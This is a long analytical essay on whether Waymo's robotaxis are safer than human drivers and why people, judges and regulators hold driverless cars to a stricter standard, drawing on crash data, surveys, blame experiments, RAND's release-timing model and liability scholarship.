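Waymo's total is 3.7 million miles short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, a gap its cars would have covered in about a week at the pace of early 2026. But they haven't passed the test, because it requires a record without deaths. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man in another car. The death counts even though the Waymo wasn't to blame, because the human death rate also includes crashes in which a driver was blameless.

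The 1.09 figure is also the wrong benchmark for this fleet. It covers deaths on all American roads, including freeways, whereas Waymo counts crashes involving its cars on city streets. Teoh and colleagues provide a closer match. Human drivers in their four areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, about 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough.

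At the same rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo's cars were in about three crashes with a serious injury or death, so no more than about three were fatal. If all three were fatal, the difference could easily be luck, because drivers who average six fatal crashes would have three or fewer about 15% of the time. If only one was fatal, luck would be an unlikely explanation, because those drivers would have one or fewer only about 2% of the time. Waymo does not publish a separate rate for fatal crashes because it says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result.

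The best evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths is indirect. Serious injuries and deaths tend to come from the same violent impacts, and Waymo has 95% fewer crashes that cause either one than human drivers do. The company also simulated how its software would have handled real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but Waymo ran the simulation itself. None of this evidence covers freeways, where speeds are higher and California has barred Waymo's driverless cars. On city streets, Waymo's cars are probably involved in fewer deaths than human drivers, but nobody can yet say how many fewer.

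### Is the human benchmark too low?

Being safer than the average driver may not be much of an achievement. Streetsblog USA makes this complaint in the headline *Report: Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026). According to Kalra and Paddock, alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes in the United States, so excluding drunk drivers would substantially lower the human death rate.

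Waymo replies that it wants to know how its cars change the status quo, and that nobody records how many miles people drive sober and attentive. Both points are fair, but the size of the reduction is a better reply. Sober and attentive drivers would need to have 82% fewer injury crashes than the average driver to match Waymo's injury rate. They may be much safer than average, but a difference that large seems unlikely.

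Newer cars do not explain the result either. In a study with the insurer Swiss Re covering 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than all drivers and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Professional drivers might be a better comparison for a taxi service. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used Uber drivers in San Francisco as its comparison, but Waymo says no public data on such drivers covers enough kinds of crash.

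Empty cars make injury figures harder to compare. A human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could be hurt, but 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS study had nobody inside. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the share of crashes that injured somebody and found that empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap between driverless cars and human drivers. Having fewer people at risk is a real benefit, but it doesn't show that the car drives better. Waymo answers that airbag crashes have fallen by the same 82%, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. That makes the airbag figure a better measure of driving than the injury figure.

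### Crashes that nobody reported

People often do not report their crashes, perhaps to avoid a higher insurance premium, but a robotaxi company has to report its own, so comparing the raw counts would be unfair to the company. Waymo corrects for this with a national estimate of underreporting, though it acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities.

If 32% of injury crashes go unreported, leaving out the correction for them lowers the benchmark from 1,024 crashes to about 696. Waymo's reduction then falls from 82% to about 74%, and the number of crashes avoided falls from 841 to about 510.

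The reduction holds up, but Waymo's publicity is harder to defend. In an announcement, Waymo (2026) called the data "unequivocal" and stated that at least 841 people had avoided injuries. On its safety page, Waymo is more careful and says that no perfect comparison exists. The figure of 841 is an estimate, and another reasonable benchmark would give a quite different number.

### Waymo as the source

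Waymo supplies the mileage data, writes the crash reports and publishes the comparison, and it profits from a good result. The wording of the reports can affect how a crash is interpreted. Jang used a language model to analyse robotaxi companies' crash descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the self-driving car had hit the other vehicle, but the model identified this in only seven. Jang thinks the companies' framing influenced the model.

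The IIHS study is only partly independent of Waymo. The researchers judged each crash themselves, but they relied on Waymo's mileage data and the companies' descriptions of the crashes. Teoh and Kidd had also written a checklist for such studies with several Waymo researchers. This is normal in a small field and does not make the results wrong, but a check by someone with access to the cars' records would still be useful.

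Waymo can reply that NHTSA requires the reports and can investigate gaps in them, that police reports and insurance claims provide other evidence, and that anyone can download its data. Its injury rate would reach the benchmark only if the cars had driven less than a fifth of the distance Waymo claims, which would be a very large error to make by accident. Leaving out serious crashes would be risky, since an injured person or the police could expose the omission.

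Other companies' records are much harder to check because only Waymo publishes enough mileage data. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) concludes that nobody can know how often the other companies' cars crash per mile. Teoh and colleagues want every company to report its miles by month and location. Until that happens, Waymo's figures don't show that self-driving cars in general are safe.

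### Being in a crash and causing one

Waymo counts every crash in which its car makes contact with something or someone, regardless of who caused it, unless the car was legally parked. The company does not publish findings of fault, which it regards as a legal question.

On the whole, this probably makes its cars look worse than they are. Of the roughly 183 injury crashes, 88 were rear-end collisions between vehicles, and in such crashes the self-driving car is usually the one in front. Across all companies, Jang found that driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit them from behind. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of its 64 crashes.

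A car can cause a rear-end crash by braking for no good reason, so being hit from behind does not prove that it drove well. If Waymo's cars often braked this way, other drivers should hit them from behind more often than they hit each other. Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often, but with only 13 crashes, the true difference could be close to zero.

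Waymo's figures also leave out crashes that its cars help cause without being touched, such as when a robotaxi stops in a junction and two other cars collide while swerving around it. Police records treat human drivers the same way, so the comparison is consistent. But if robotaxis block roads more often than people do, as they did during the San Francisco power cut, the comparison would still understate the harm they cause.

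### Who bears the remaining risk

In the invented city, total injuries halved while pedestrians and cyclists became slightly worse off. This is one reason Philip Koopman thinks a good average is never enough to show that a car is acceptably safe. In his book *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022) and later work with William Widen, he argues that a car with fewer crashes overall could still shift risk onto vulnerable people, drive negligently in particular situations or have a dangerous defect that its maker knows about. In his view, saving lives elsewhere doesn't make any of these acceptable.

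The published figures do not suggest that Waymo has shifted risk onto people outside cars. Waymo reports seven crashes that injured pedestrians, against a benchmark of 93, and nine that injured cyclists, against 65. Teoh and colleagues found a cyclist crash rate 19% higher than that of human drivers, but they had only three crashes to work from, so the true rate could be anywhere from 62% lower than the human rate to almost four times as high.

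But a figure for all pedestrians is also an average, so it would hide a higher risk to schoolchildren or road workers, the two groups that Waymo's repeated failures around buses and closed lanes endangered. Waymo could publish separate figures for these groups, although the numbers would be small for years.

More driving could also shift risk onto other people. If Waymo's cars replace human driving and have 82% fewer injury crashes, they could drive more than five times as far as the human drivers they replace before injuries rose. If they replace train journeys, or drive around empty between passengers, every extra mile adds some risk. Waymo is therefore wrong to argue that it would have to increase total traffic by more than 80% before it caused a net increase in crashes. The effect depends on how people would otherwise have travelled, which crash rates per mile don't measure.

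### Rule-breaking that has not hurt anyone

Waymo's recalls list 24 times its cars entered closed freeway lanes. None of these incidents appears in the injury figures, because nobody was hurt and the comparison excludes freeways anyway. Nusca cites both the company's 95% reduction and the California regulator's description of its cars as an "imminent hazard" on the freeway. Both can be true, because the reduction is in crashes with serious injuries or deaths on city streets, while the regulator was describing a specific weakness on freeways.

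Waymo's strongest reply would be that human drivers break rules too. Four of them passed the stopped school bus in Austin before the Waymo did. Nobody knows how often people drive into closed lanes, so the 24 cases can't be compared with a human rate. A company could fairly object if a regulator counted every violation by its cars and almost none by anyone else.

That would be a good reason not to rank Waymo below human drivers, but the violations would still warrant action. A person who drives into roadworks has made one mistake, but when a self-driving car does it, thousands of other cars may have the same fault. The violations also reveal the weakness before anyone is hurt, while an injury rate would reveal it only after cars had hit road workers. Under the careful and competent standard, driving at speed through a coned-off lane is a failure the first time it happens.

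### Whether counting can settle it

Jack Stilgoe, a social scientist who has studied self-driving cars, has a more basic doubt about these figures. He and his colleagues interviewed 50 people who develop, research or make policy for the technology. Some thought that enough miles with a low enough crash rate would demonstrate safety. Others started with how the system works, why it fails and who can check it. Several considered mileage a poor measure, since driving a hundred miles of straight, empty road proves very little, but companies kept announcing it.

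Stilgoe thinks that asking "how safe is safe enough?" also requires asking what the cars are for and whose safety is at stake. People may reasonably accept a risk from an ambulance that they would not accept from a taxi. The people at risk are also often not the ones who benefit. For example, a pedestrian hit by a robotaxi may never have wanted one on the street.

He is right that no crash rate can answer those questions. But the crash data have improved a great deal since his interviews ended in 2021, when Waymo had driven a tiny fraction of its present distance. The limits of crash statistics are no longer a good enough reason to doubt that its cars injure fewer people on city streets. Waymo says its crash comparison does not determine whether the cars are safe enough. It addresses that question in its safety case, which has to cover hazards that have not yet caused a crash.

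## Why machines are held to a stricter standard

Waymo has to persuade regulators with its safety case, but passengers and judges apply their own standards. In surveys, people want a self-driving car to be much safer than an average human driver. In experiments, they tend to blame it more than they would blame a person for the same crash. Some researchers consider this stricter standard a bias that will delay a technology that saves lives. There are also sensible reasons to be wary of a machine, and each needs its own test, because some would apply to a human driver too.

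### How safe a car people would ride in

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, surveyed 4,566 people in three preregistered studies. In the first, 1,745 Americans gave the lowest level of safety at which they would accept a ride. Half answered about a self-driving Uber or Lyft, and half about a human driver whose safety the company had measured. Only 11% of respondents would ride in a self-driving car that avoided 10% of the accidents that average drivers have.

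The researchers also asked what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove like the respondent. The median answer was 66%. People who rated their own driving highly also wanted a safer car, which is logical, since someone who really has 66% fewer accidents than average would be worse off in a car that has 10% fewer.

The 66% figure does not prove that people overrate themselves. Suppose one of ten drivers has had 11 accidents and the other nine have had one each. The average is two, so those nine are all 50% safer than average. The second study avoided this problem by asking 896 Americans where they ranked among all drivers. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of them. Since only half of drivers can be in the safer half, many respondents must have been wrong.

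People also preferred a human taxi driver to an equally safe self-driving car. Overconfidence in their own driving cannot explain this, because a passenger is not driving in either case. Psychologists call it algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs at least as well as a person. The preference appeared at most safety levels, although in the first study the difference was clear only for vehicles at least 75% safer than average. A few people were more tolerant of the self-driving car. In the second study, 19 people would have ridden in one that ranked among the worst drivers in the country, but only one would have accepted a human driver that bad.

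The third study tested whether correcting people's self-image would make them less demanding. Half of its 1,925 participants read that most people think they are better than average at things like driving. Those participants rated themselves at about the 61st percentile, compared with the 73rd for the other half, and they demanded less of human taxi drivers. Their demands on self-driving cars fell so little that the change could have been due to chance. On average across the whole study, participants wanted a human driver to be safer than 68% of drivers and a self-driving car to be safer than 79%.

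People's opinion of their own driving is therefore correlated with the standard they set for the car, but probably does not determine it. Their opinion of other drivers also seems to matter little. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement of AI*, analysed a national American survey from 2024. People who worried about dangerous driving in their area were slightly more favourable to AI as a driver but less enthusiastic about AI in general, and the two effects almost cancelled out. Advertisements about drunk and distracted motorists might therefore do little to increase acceptance of robotaxis.

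### Four or five times as safe

People may find it hard to put a number on the safety they want. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) instead asked 499 people in China to rate how acceptable various risks were, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people. One group rated the risks for human-driven cars and the other for self-driving cars. The researchers then compared the levels of risk that a given share of each group would accept. In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent did the same with 549 people in South Korea and compared the two countries.

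| Type of harm | How many times safer than human-driven cars, China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Injury | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Death | 4.7 | 5.5 |

Waymo may already meet the stricter standard for injuries. Its cars are about 5.6 times as safe as human drivers according to its published injury figures, or 2.2 times as safe under the least favourable benchmark, which is just short of the Chinese figure. Nobody can yet tell whether they meet it for deaths.

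The ratios are more believable than the absolute risk levels behind them. Half of the South Korean respondents would accept human-driven cars only if the risk of death were about an eighth of the actual risk, yet most people there still use the roads. Half would accept self-driving cars only at about one thirty-eighth of the actual risk. Respondents seem to be expressing a hope more than setting a condition for getting into a car.

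Liu and colleagues also studied why people accept less risk from a machine. They asked 292 Chinese students to imagine a taxi ride, either with a human driver or in a self-driving car, and described each as being as safe as the average human driver. The students accepted less risk from the car mainly because they trusted its driving less, not because they found it more frightening. In a further study, both distrust and fear helped explain why people were less willing to ride.

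On a charitable interpretation, a student who is told that a new kind of car is as safe as an average driver may ask for a safety margin out of caution, because they doubt the claim. The request reflects a double standard if the student believes the claim and still wants the margin. The surveys do not clearly distinguish between these two reasons.

### Blame when nobody is driving

When a person and a machine share the driving and both make mistakes, people tend to blame the person more. When nobody in the car has to drive, they place the blame elsewhere. In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?* (2020), 396 participants put little blame on the user of a fully autonomous car that had hit a pedestrian.

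*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) compared how much people blame a machine driving alone and a human driving alone. In the first study, 198 people each read six stories about a mistake that led to a crash. Some read about simple situations, which most drivers handle easily, and others about complex ones. Participants blamed the machine more than the human for the same mistakes, and blamed both more when the situation was simple.

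The second study, with 317 people, added novel situations, which are rare and require the driver to improvise, as when the only way past a stationary vehicle is to cross the central line illegally. The researchers expected people to make allowances for the weaknesses of each kind of driver, and so to blame a machine less than a human in novel situations and more in complex ones. Participants blamed the machine more in both. The result for simple situations was inconclusive.

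These differences were small. The published test results imply that whether the driver was a human or a machine explained about 3% of the variation in blame in the first study and under 2% in the second. In the second study, the type of situation explained about 27%. Franklin and colleagues argue that news coverage and conversation could magnify a small difference, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

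Participants thought the machine slightly more likely than the human to make a mistake, so they did not blame it more because they had expected it to drive better. The researchers asked about this only after the stories, which may have influenced the answers. Still, it is odd to expect less of a driver and blame it more, unless people think a machine should have to meet a higher standard before anyone lets it drive.

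More recent experiments found a less uniform pattern. *Should AI be allowed to break the law?* (Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues, January 2026) gave British participants nine stories in which a car crossed the centre line, for example to avoid a pedestrian or overtake a cyclist. The driver was either a human professional or a machine, each with "an impeccable safety record". Some stories ended in a collision and others in a near miss.

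When crossing the line was illegal, participants blamed the machine more than the human. When it was legal, they blamed the machine more only in emergencies, perhaps because they expect software to react faster. The type of driver again explained little of the variation, at most about 4%. Whether the story ended in a collision explained between a fifth and a third of it, even though the outcome depended on someone else's actions. In a third experiment, participants also blamed the machine more when it obeyed the law and stayed behind the line.

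*The Double Standard of Ownership* notes that people often blame artificial agents less than humans, but often blame self-driving cars more than human drivers. This may be partly because cars can kill bystanders, but the experiments on cars cannot show this because they did not include other machines.

### What 967 judges did

These attitudes matter to car makers because people who hold them may sit on juries. Marchant (2020) warned that manufacturers could often be held liable even when the car was not at fault. In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022) tested whether judges would avoid such mistakes. They studied 967 judges, nearly all of them trial judges, at training conferences in the United States and Canada.

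Every judge read about a taxi that hit a pedestrian after sunlight flashed off a mirrored building. The flash fooled a human driver's eyes in one version and a self-driving car's sensors in the other. Both versions stated that the two kinds of taxi had similar accident rates, and the same company owned both.

In one experiment, the judges divided the fault between the taxi company and a pedestrian who was jaywalking and had glanced at her phone. In the other, the company had accepted full liability for hitting a man in a crosswalk, and the judges decided only how much to award him for pain and suffering.

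| | Human-driven taxi | Self-driving taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of fault given to the taxi company | 43% | 52% |
| Judges who gave the company at least half the fault | 51% | 67% |
| Average award for pain and suffering | $256,000 | $330,000 |
| Median award | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Judges who awarded nothing | 21 of 167 | 9 of 172 |
| Judges who awarded $1 million or more | 15 of 167 | 23 of 172 |

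The nine-point difference in fault is modest, a little over a third of a standard deviation, but it can change the outcome of a case. In the three states where judges took part in this experiment, a pedestrian who bears more than half the fault gets nothing. If her losses were $10,000, a judge who assigned 52% of the fault to the self-driving taxi would award her $5,200, while one who assigned 43% to the human-driven taxi would award her nothing.

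A developer can add another kind of sensor to a self-driving taxi and test it near mirrored buildings, but a human driver fooled by glare cannot replace their eyes. A judge who considered this could reasonably find the self-driving taxi more at fault than a human-driven one. The human driver's name also mattered. Judges in Minnesota and Texas gave the taxi 39% of the fault when its driver was called Brad and 47% when she was called Bonnie, and Bonnie's result was not clearly different from the self-driving taxi's. The apparent penalty for being a machine therefore depends partly on which human it is compared with.

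The damages are harder to defend. The stiff neck was the same whoever was driving, and the company had already accepted liability, so better sensors should not have affected the award. Yet the average award was 29% higher for the self-driving taxi. A few very large awards affect that average, and the typical judge awarded the same amount in both versions, but the difference remained statistically significant in an analysis that gave the largest awards less weight. The difference was concentrated among Republican judges, who awarded an average of $172,000 against the human-driven taxi and $365,000 against the self-driving one. Democratic judges awarded an average of $409,000 and $430,000, respectively.

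Rachlinski and Wistrich suggest that some judges may have imagined a harder impact when the car drove itself, since human drivers often brake at the last moment, and that others may have used the award to punish the company. They think bias is the best overall explanation. That seems right for the damages, though bias evidently affected some judges much more than others.

### What a short story leaves out

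All this evidence comes from people answering questions about hypothetical cars. A survey respondent can ask for a car that never crashes without having to wait for a human-driven taxi instead. These judges read about a page, whereas in a real trial they would hear from engineers and lawyers for days. Many of them declined to set an award, and some complained that they had too little information.

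Answers can also change quickly. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, reading nine invented stories shifted participants' general trust in self-driving cars. Trust rose when a car made a legal manoeuvre and narrowly avoided a collision, and it could fall when an illegal manoeuvre ended in a crash. Watching robotaxis drive past for a year might change trust much more than this half-hour questionnaire did.

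Shariff and colleagues ran their third study in May 2018, two months after the Tempe crash and long before most Americans could hail a driverless car. The popularity of Waymo's rides since then shows that many people will use these cars well before they are perfect. The surveys may still have been right, because people who refused a car that was 10% safer might accept one with 82% fewer injury crashes. Passengers also choose to ride, so their behaviour reveals little about people who stay away or about pedestrians.

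At least one experiment came closer to real driving. Rachlinski and Wistrich describe a study by Waytz, Heafner and Epley in which people in a driving simulator had a crash that another car had clearly caused. Those who had been driving blamed the other car, while those who had been using an automated system put some of the blame on the system. A simulator cannot fully reproduce real driving, but this suggests that the results do not come only from how researchers word their stories.

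### The case for calling it a bias

Algorithm aversion is the strongest evidence of bias, because people in the surveys still preferred a human driver when the machine was equally safe. Drivers' inflated view of their own ability is weaker evidence. It may lead some of them to refuse a car that would protect them, but correcting it barely changed the standard people set for the machine.

Unfamiliarity probably contributes as well. People generally fear new and unusual risks more than common ones, and a robotaxi crash gets more news coverage than an ordinary crash. If unfamiliarity is the main cause, the stricter standard should fade as the cars become common. Rachlinski and Wistrich think this could happen, though they also cite a warning that first impressions of automated driving may be hard to change.

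Companies may make the problem worse by promising safety. People react especially badly when something meant to protect them causes harm, which psychologists call betrayal aversion. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose between two vaccines. One had a 2% chance of not working. The other had a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. Participants were willing to choose the less effective vaccine to avoid that 0.01% risk. A car advertised as a lifesaver may provoke the same reaction when it kills someone.

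If the stricter standard is a bias, it could lead to more deaths. Shariff and colleagues cite a RAND projection that introducing self-driving cars when they are 10% safer than the average driver, rather than waiting until they are nearly perfect, would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. The projection assumes that people would use the cars and that early crashes would not turn the public against them. Shariff and colleagues' own surveys give reason to doubt this.

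### The same harm from two fleets

There are four main reasons for holding self-driving cars to a stricter standard: they endanger people who never agreed to the risk, one fault can repeat across a fleet, a company profits, and machines make mistakes that no attentive person would. These concerns are real, but they mostly justify treating a machine's failures differently, rather than requiring it to injure fewer people than human drivers are allowed to.

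Suppose a taxi company runs two fleets in one town, one with human drivers and one without. Each year, both fleets cover the same distance and injure 20 people, with equally severe injuries, and nobody disputes the figures. If the fleets differ in no other way, closing only the driverless one would not reduce injuries, because its passengers would take human-driven taxis instead, and those would injure another 20 people a year.

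Now suppose the human drivers injure ten passengers and ten pedestrians, while the driverless cars injure five passengers and 15 pedestrians. The total is the same, but pedestrians have a fair complaint about the driverless fleet because they bear more of the danger and get none of the rides. They would have the same complaint if the human drivers had injured 15 of them, so the objection is to shifting risk on to other people, whoever is driving. That objection also cannot explain the survey results, since Shariff and colleagues asked people about rides they would choose to take. Rafe and Das cite a study in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed self-driving cars more favourably than regular drivers did.

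A clearer difference between human drivers and driverless cars is that one fault can repeat across a whole driverless fleet. Suppose a human-driven fleet and a driverless fleet each injure 200 people over ten years. The human drivers injure about 20 every year, but the driverless cars injure nobody for nine years and then 200 people in one weekend, after a bad software update. The hospitals cannot cope, and nobody could have predicted the injuries from the previous nine years' record. A town could reasonably accept a slightly higher total to avoid such a weekend, but it would do better to require the company to try each update on a few cars first.

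Shared software also has the advantage that every car can be corrected quickly. An expert interviewed for *‘That’s just weird’*, who worked for an operator, said it might take 40 years to stop local drivers speeding past a school, whereas an update could change every self-driving car by the next day. A repair should therefore count in a company's favour, but Waymo's repeated recalls over closed lanes are a good reason to ask for proof that a repair works.

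Shared software also makes it partly reasonable to judge other self-driving cars by one of them. Zhang and colleagues found that trust in a particular self-driving car depended heavily on people's opinion of the technology, while trust in a human driver depended mostly on that person's driving. They compare this to the way people see members of an unfamiliar group as all alike. Two Waymo cars running the same release really are alike, but it is a mistake to extend a judgement about them to a different company's cars.

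The same company profits from both fleets, so profit does not distinguish them. That was also true of the taxis in the judges' experiments, yet the judges treated the self-driving one more harshly. Profit matters when a company saves money by leaving a danger in place. If ten of the driverless fleet's 20 injuries came from a fault that the company had decided was too expensive to fix, it deserves more blame for those ten than for ten it could not have prevented. It would deserve the same blame if it had saved money on the human drivers' brakes. The fleets still differ in one way, because a human driver who takes a risk may be hurt in the crash, while the executives who approve a software release are usually not in the car. Inspections and penalties can give those executives a reason to be cautious, as the risk of injury does for drivers.

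The last concern is that driverless cars make mistakes no human driver would make. A University of Oxford (2022) law blog gives the example of a car that fails to recognise an ambulance parked in the road and hits it without slowing down. Suppose all 20 of the driverless fleet's injuries happened like this, and all 20 of the human fleet's happened because drivers were looking at their phones. An attentive human would have avoided all 40, so it is unfair to compare only the driverless car's worst mistakes with how an attentive person drives. An injury is also no worse because software caused it.

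Strange mistakes don't seem to explain the extra blame that people assign to machines either. Franklin and colleagues found the clearest differences in blame between machines and humans in novel and complex situations. If strange mistakes were the reason, the machine should have received the most extra blame in simple situations, where a human would hardly ever go wrong.

But a strange mistake makes a car harder to predict. A pedestrian can see that a driver is looking down and wait on the kerb, but cannot see that software has misread the road. A strange mistake also suggests that the car may have other weaknesses nobody has found, so the town has less reason to expect only 20 injuries next year. A safety margin is sensible until the cars have driven there long enough on the same software to reduce that doubt.

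## How expected error rates shape rules and liability

A safety margin protects people only when a government or court applies it. A regulator can keep self-driving cars off the road until they are a certain amount safer than human drivers, or allow them earlier and restrict them when they go wrong. Courts can make companies pay for the crashes that still happen. Each of these decisions depends on a view about how many errors are acceptable, and liability rules also determine who pays for them.

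### How long to wait

Shariff and colleagues cite a projection that early release could save hundreds of thousands of lives. The projection comes from a model that Nidhi Kalra and David Groves built at RAND in 2017. *The Enemy of Good*, their report, compares releasing the cars to consumers when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

In outline, the model multiplies the miles that people and software drive each year by their respective death rates, then adds up the deaths over several decades. The user must supply the assumptions behind these figures: how much Americans would drive without self-driving cars, how quickly ordinary cars become safer, how quickly self-driving cars spread, whether they lead people to travel more, and how safe they are at first and later. Kalra and Groves (2017) state in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety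 (MAVS)* that the model predicts none of these. They ran it on 500 combinations of assumptions, two of which appear in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017).

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Cars drive 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
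| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early release saved more lives over the long term in all 500 cases, and over the short term in most of them. This is because drivers take decades to replace their cars, which makes a late start hard to make up, and because the software learns from driving. In the early scenario, the cars are about 90% safer by 2035, five years before the cautious policy allows their sale.

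The conclusion of *The Enemy of Good* depends heavily on its assumption about learning. The paper accepts that waiting might cause few additional deaths if the cars could improve quickly without widespread deployment, but calls such improvement implausible. It looks more plausible now. Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark after 271 million driverless miles, which is less than 0.01% of what Americans drive in a year. Waymo did this by carrying passengers in a few cities and adding more over time, an approach somewhere between RAND's two policies. Nobody has shown the same improvement for deaths or on freeways.

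A 10% threshold would also be very hard to enforce. Estimating a death rate to within 10% takes about 35 billion miles of driving by Kalra and Paddock's method, or 130 times Waymo's total, so a regulator could confirm that the cars met the threshold only long after releasing them. Injuries are more common, so a regulator could estimate their rate much sooner.

Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a self-driving start-up, when the report came out. RAND disclosed this and said the relationship did not influence the work. Anyone who distrusts the result can rerun the model with other inputs, which seems a better check than guessing at motives.

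### What a backlash would cost

The model includes deaths but not the public's reaction to them. Kalra warned that a backlash against one crash "could grind the industry to a halt", and thought the right threshold was probably between barely better than average and nearly perfect. According to Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, Groves feared that the technology might "get put on ice for 20 years".

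RAND's two scenarios give a rough idea of how likely a backlash would have to be for early release to save fewer lives than the cautious policy. Suppose a disaster soon after early release kept the cars off the road until 2070, and call its probability p. Early release would then save 1.1 million × (1 − p) lives on average, which falls to the cautious policy's 580,000 when p is about 47%. A 20-year freeze would do less damage, because cars withdrawn in the early 2020s would return in the early 2040s, about when the cautious policy would have released them. They would, however, return with less practice and less public trust.

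On those figures, the objection holds only if disaster is about as likely as not and the ban is close to permanent. But the figures come from a scenario in which waiting leads to many deaths. If waiting meant losing only 50,000 of the 1.1 million lives, a 5% chance of a permanent ban would be enough to make waiting the better policy. The case for waiting therefore depends on the same question about learning. It also assumes that a late launch would avoid a backlash, which nobody can guarantee.

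Experience so far suggests that a bad crash hurts the company involved more than the technology. Uber sold its self-driving unit after the Tempe death, and Cruise lost its California permit in 2023, yet Waymo kept expanding. These are only two cases, and neither involved many deaths. A faulty update that killed dozens of people in a weekend could set back the technology as a whole.

Public reluctance can slow adoption even without a disaster, since few of the people Shariff and colleagues surveyed would ride in a car only 10% safer than average. RAND's early scenario partly accounts for this by assuming that self-driving cars take 40 years to reach 80% of miles driven, compared with 30 in the late scenario. But if hardly anybody bought the early cars, they would save few lives and developers would learn little from them.

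### Total harm and particular failures

Once cars are on the road, a regulator can judge them by the rate of injuries or deaths per mile, or by type of incident. A rule about incidents forbids a particular behaviour, such as entering a closed lane, however safe the fleet is overall.

In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) use an extreme example to show what a good rate can hide. They imagine that self-driving cars halve road deaths, but every person the cars harm is a child getting on or off a school bus. A regulator who looked only at the total would have to be satisfied. They add that courts do not excuse a homicide because the person who committed it has saved a thousand lives.

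American regulators already act mostly on particular types of incident. NHTSA usually acts against an unreasonable risk in one feature, as in 2022, when Tesla recalled cars because they rolled through stop signs. Koopman and Widen think the agency would have to expand its traditional approach dramatically to ban a whole vehicle over its crash rate. The federal government is drafting requirements for how self-driving cars behave on the road, in response to recent mishaps, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

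A regulator might restrict self-driving cars with an excellent overall record if they perform badly in particular conditions. For example, a hypothetical fleet drives 100 million miles a year, including one million past roadworks. Human drivers would have 400 injury crashes over that distance, four of them at roadworks. The fleet has only 89, but 20 of them are at roadworks.

| Regulator's decision | Injury crashes a year |
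|---|---|
| Leave the fleet alone | 89 |
| Keep it away from roadworks | 73 |
| Take it off the road | 400 |

The table assumes that human drivers make any trips the fleet cannot. With no restrictions, the fleet has 78% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so it would pass almost any test based on its overall crash rate, even though it is five times as dangerous around road workers. Keeping it away from roadworks would prevent 16 crashes, while suspending it altogether would cause 311 more. California's November order was closer to the roadworks restriction, since it took Waymo's driverless cars off freeways but did not restrict its city service.

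An injury rate also misses harm that involves no injury. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that the city's complaints about Waymo in July 2026 concerned traffic jams on the Fourth of July and malfunctions during power cuts. If a stranded car delays an ambulance and the patient dies, the death is unlikely to appear in crash statistics.

People can also credit a low crash rate to the wrong part of the car. Koopman and Widen describe a fleet that is safer than older cars only because it has automatic emergency braking, while its driving software makes it slightly less safe than the same car driven by a person. They call this a "risk subsidy". They cite an analysis of one driver-assistance feature whose early users had an estimated 11% more crashes with it on than off. The sensible comparison is with the same car with the feature off.

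Rules about incidents also miss some dangers. Regulators can only forbid failures that they have seen or imagined, and under the recall system they often wait for several complaints first. A company can also satisfy a rule while creating a different danger. For example, cars that brake hard whenever they detect a cone may stop entering closed lanes but start causing rear-end crashes, which a rule about lanes would not cover.

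It seems best for the regulator to use a fleet's error rate to decide whether the fleet may operate at all, and incidents to decide where and under what conditions. The regulator should also recheck the rate after each restriction, in case it has made things worse.

### One company's bill

A company that satisfies its regulators may still have to pay for its cars' crashes. Suppose human drivers cause 1,000 crashes at $100,000 each, for a total of $100 million shared among many drivers and insurers. A self-driving fleet covers the same distance and causes 180 such crashes, costing $18 million. Society is $82 million better off, but one company owes the whole $18 million.

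In *The Coming Collision Between Autonomous Vehicles and the Liability System*, Marchant and Lindor (2012) argue that this shift could deter companies from making a safer product. In the federal survey they cite, vehicle problems were the primary cause of 130 of 5,471 crashes. At that rate, manufacturers of ordinary cars would pay for about 24 of the 1,000 human-driven crashes, or $2.4 million. The manufacturer's bill would be more than seven times as large with self-driving cars, even though there would be 82% fewer crashes.

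They expect courts to make this worse. A defect claim usually requires an alternative design, and after a crash an expert can nearly always find some small software change that qualifies. The cost of that change will look trivial beside a death. But before the crash, the developer could have made countless small changes and had no way of knowing which one would matter. The car's overall safety does not defeat the claim, because the court compares the car with a slightly better version of itself rather than with a human driver.

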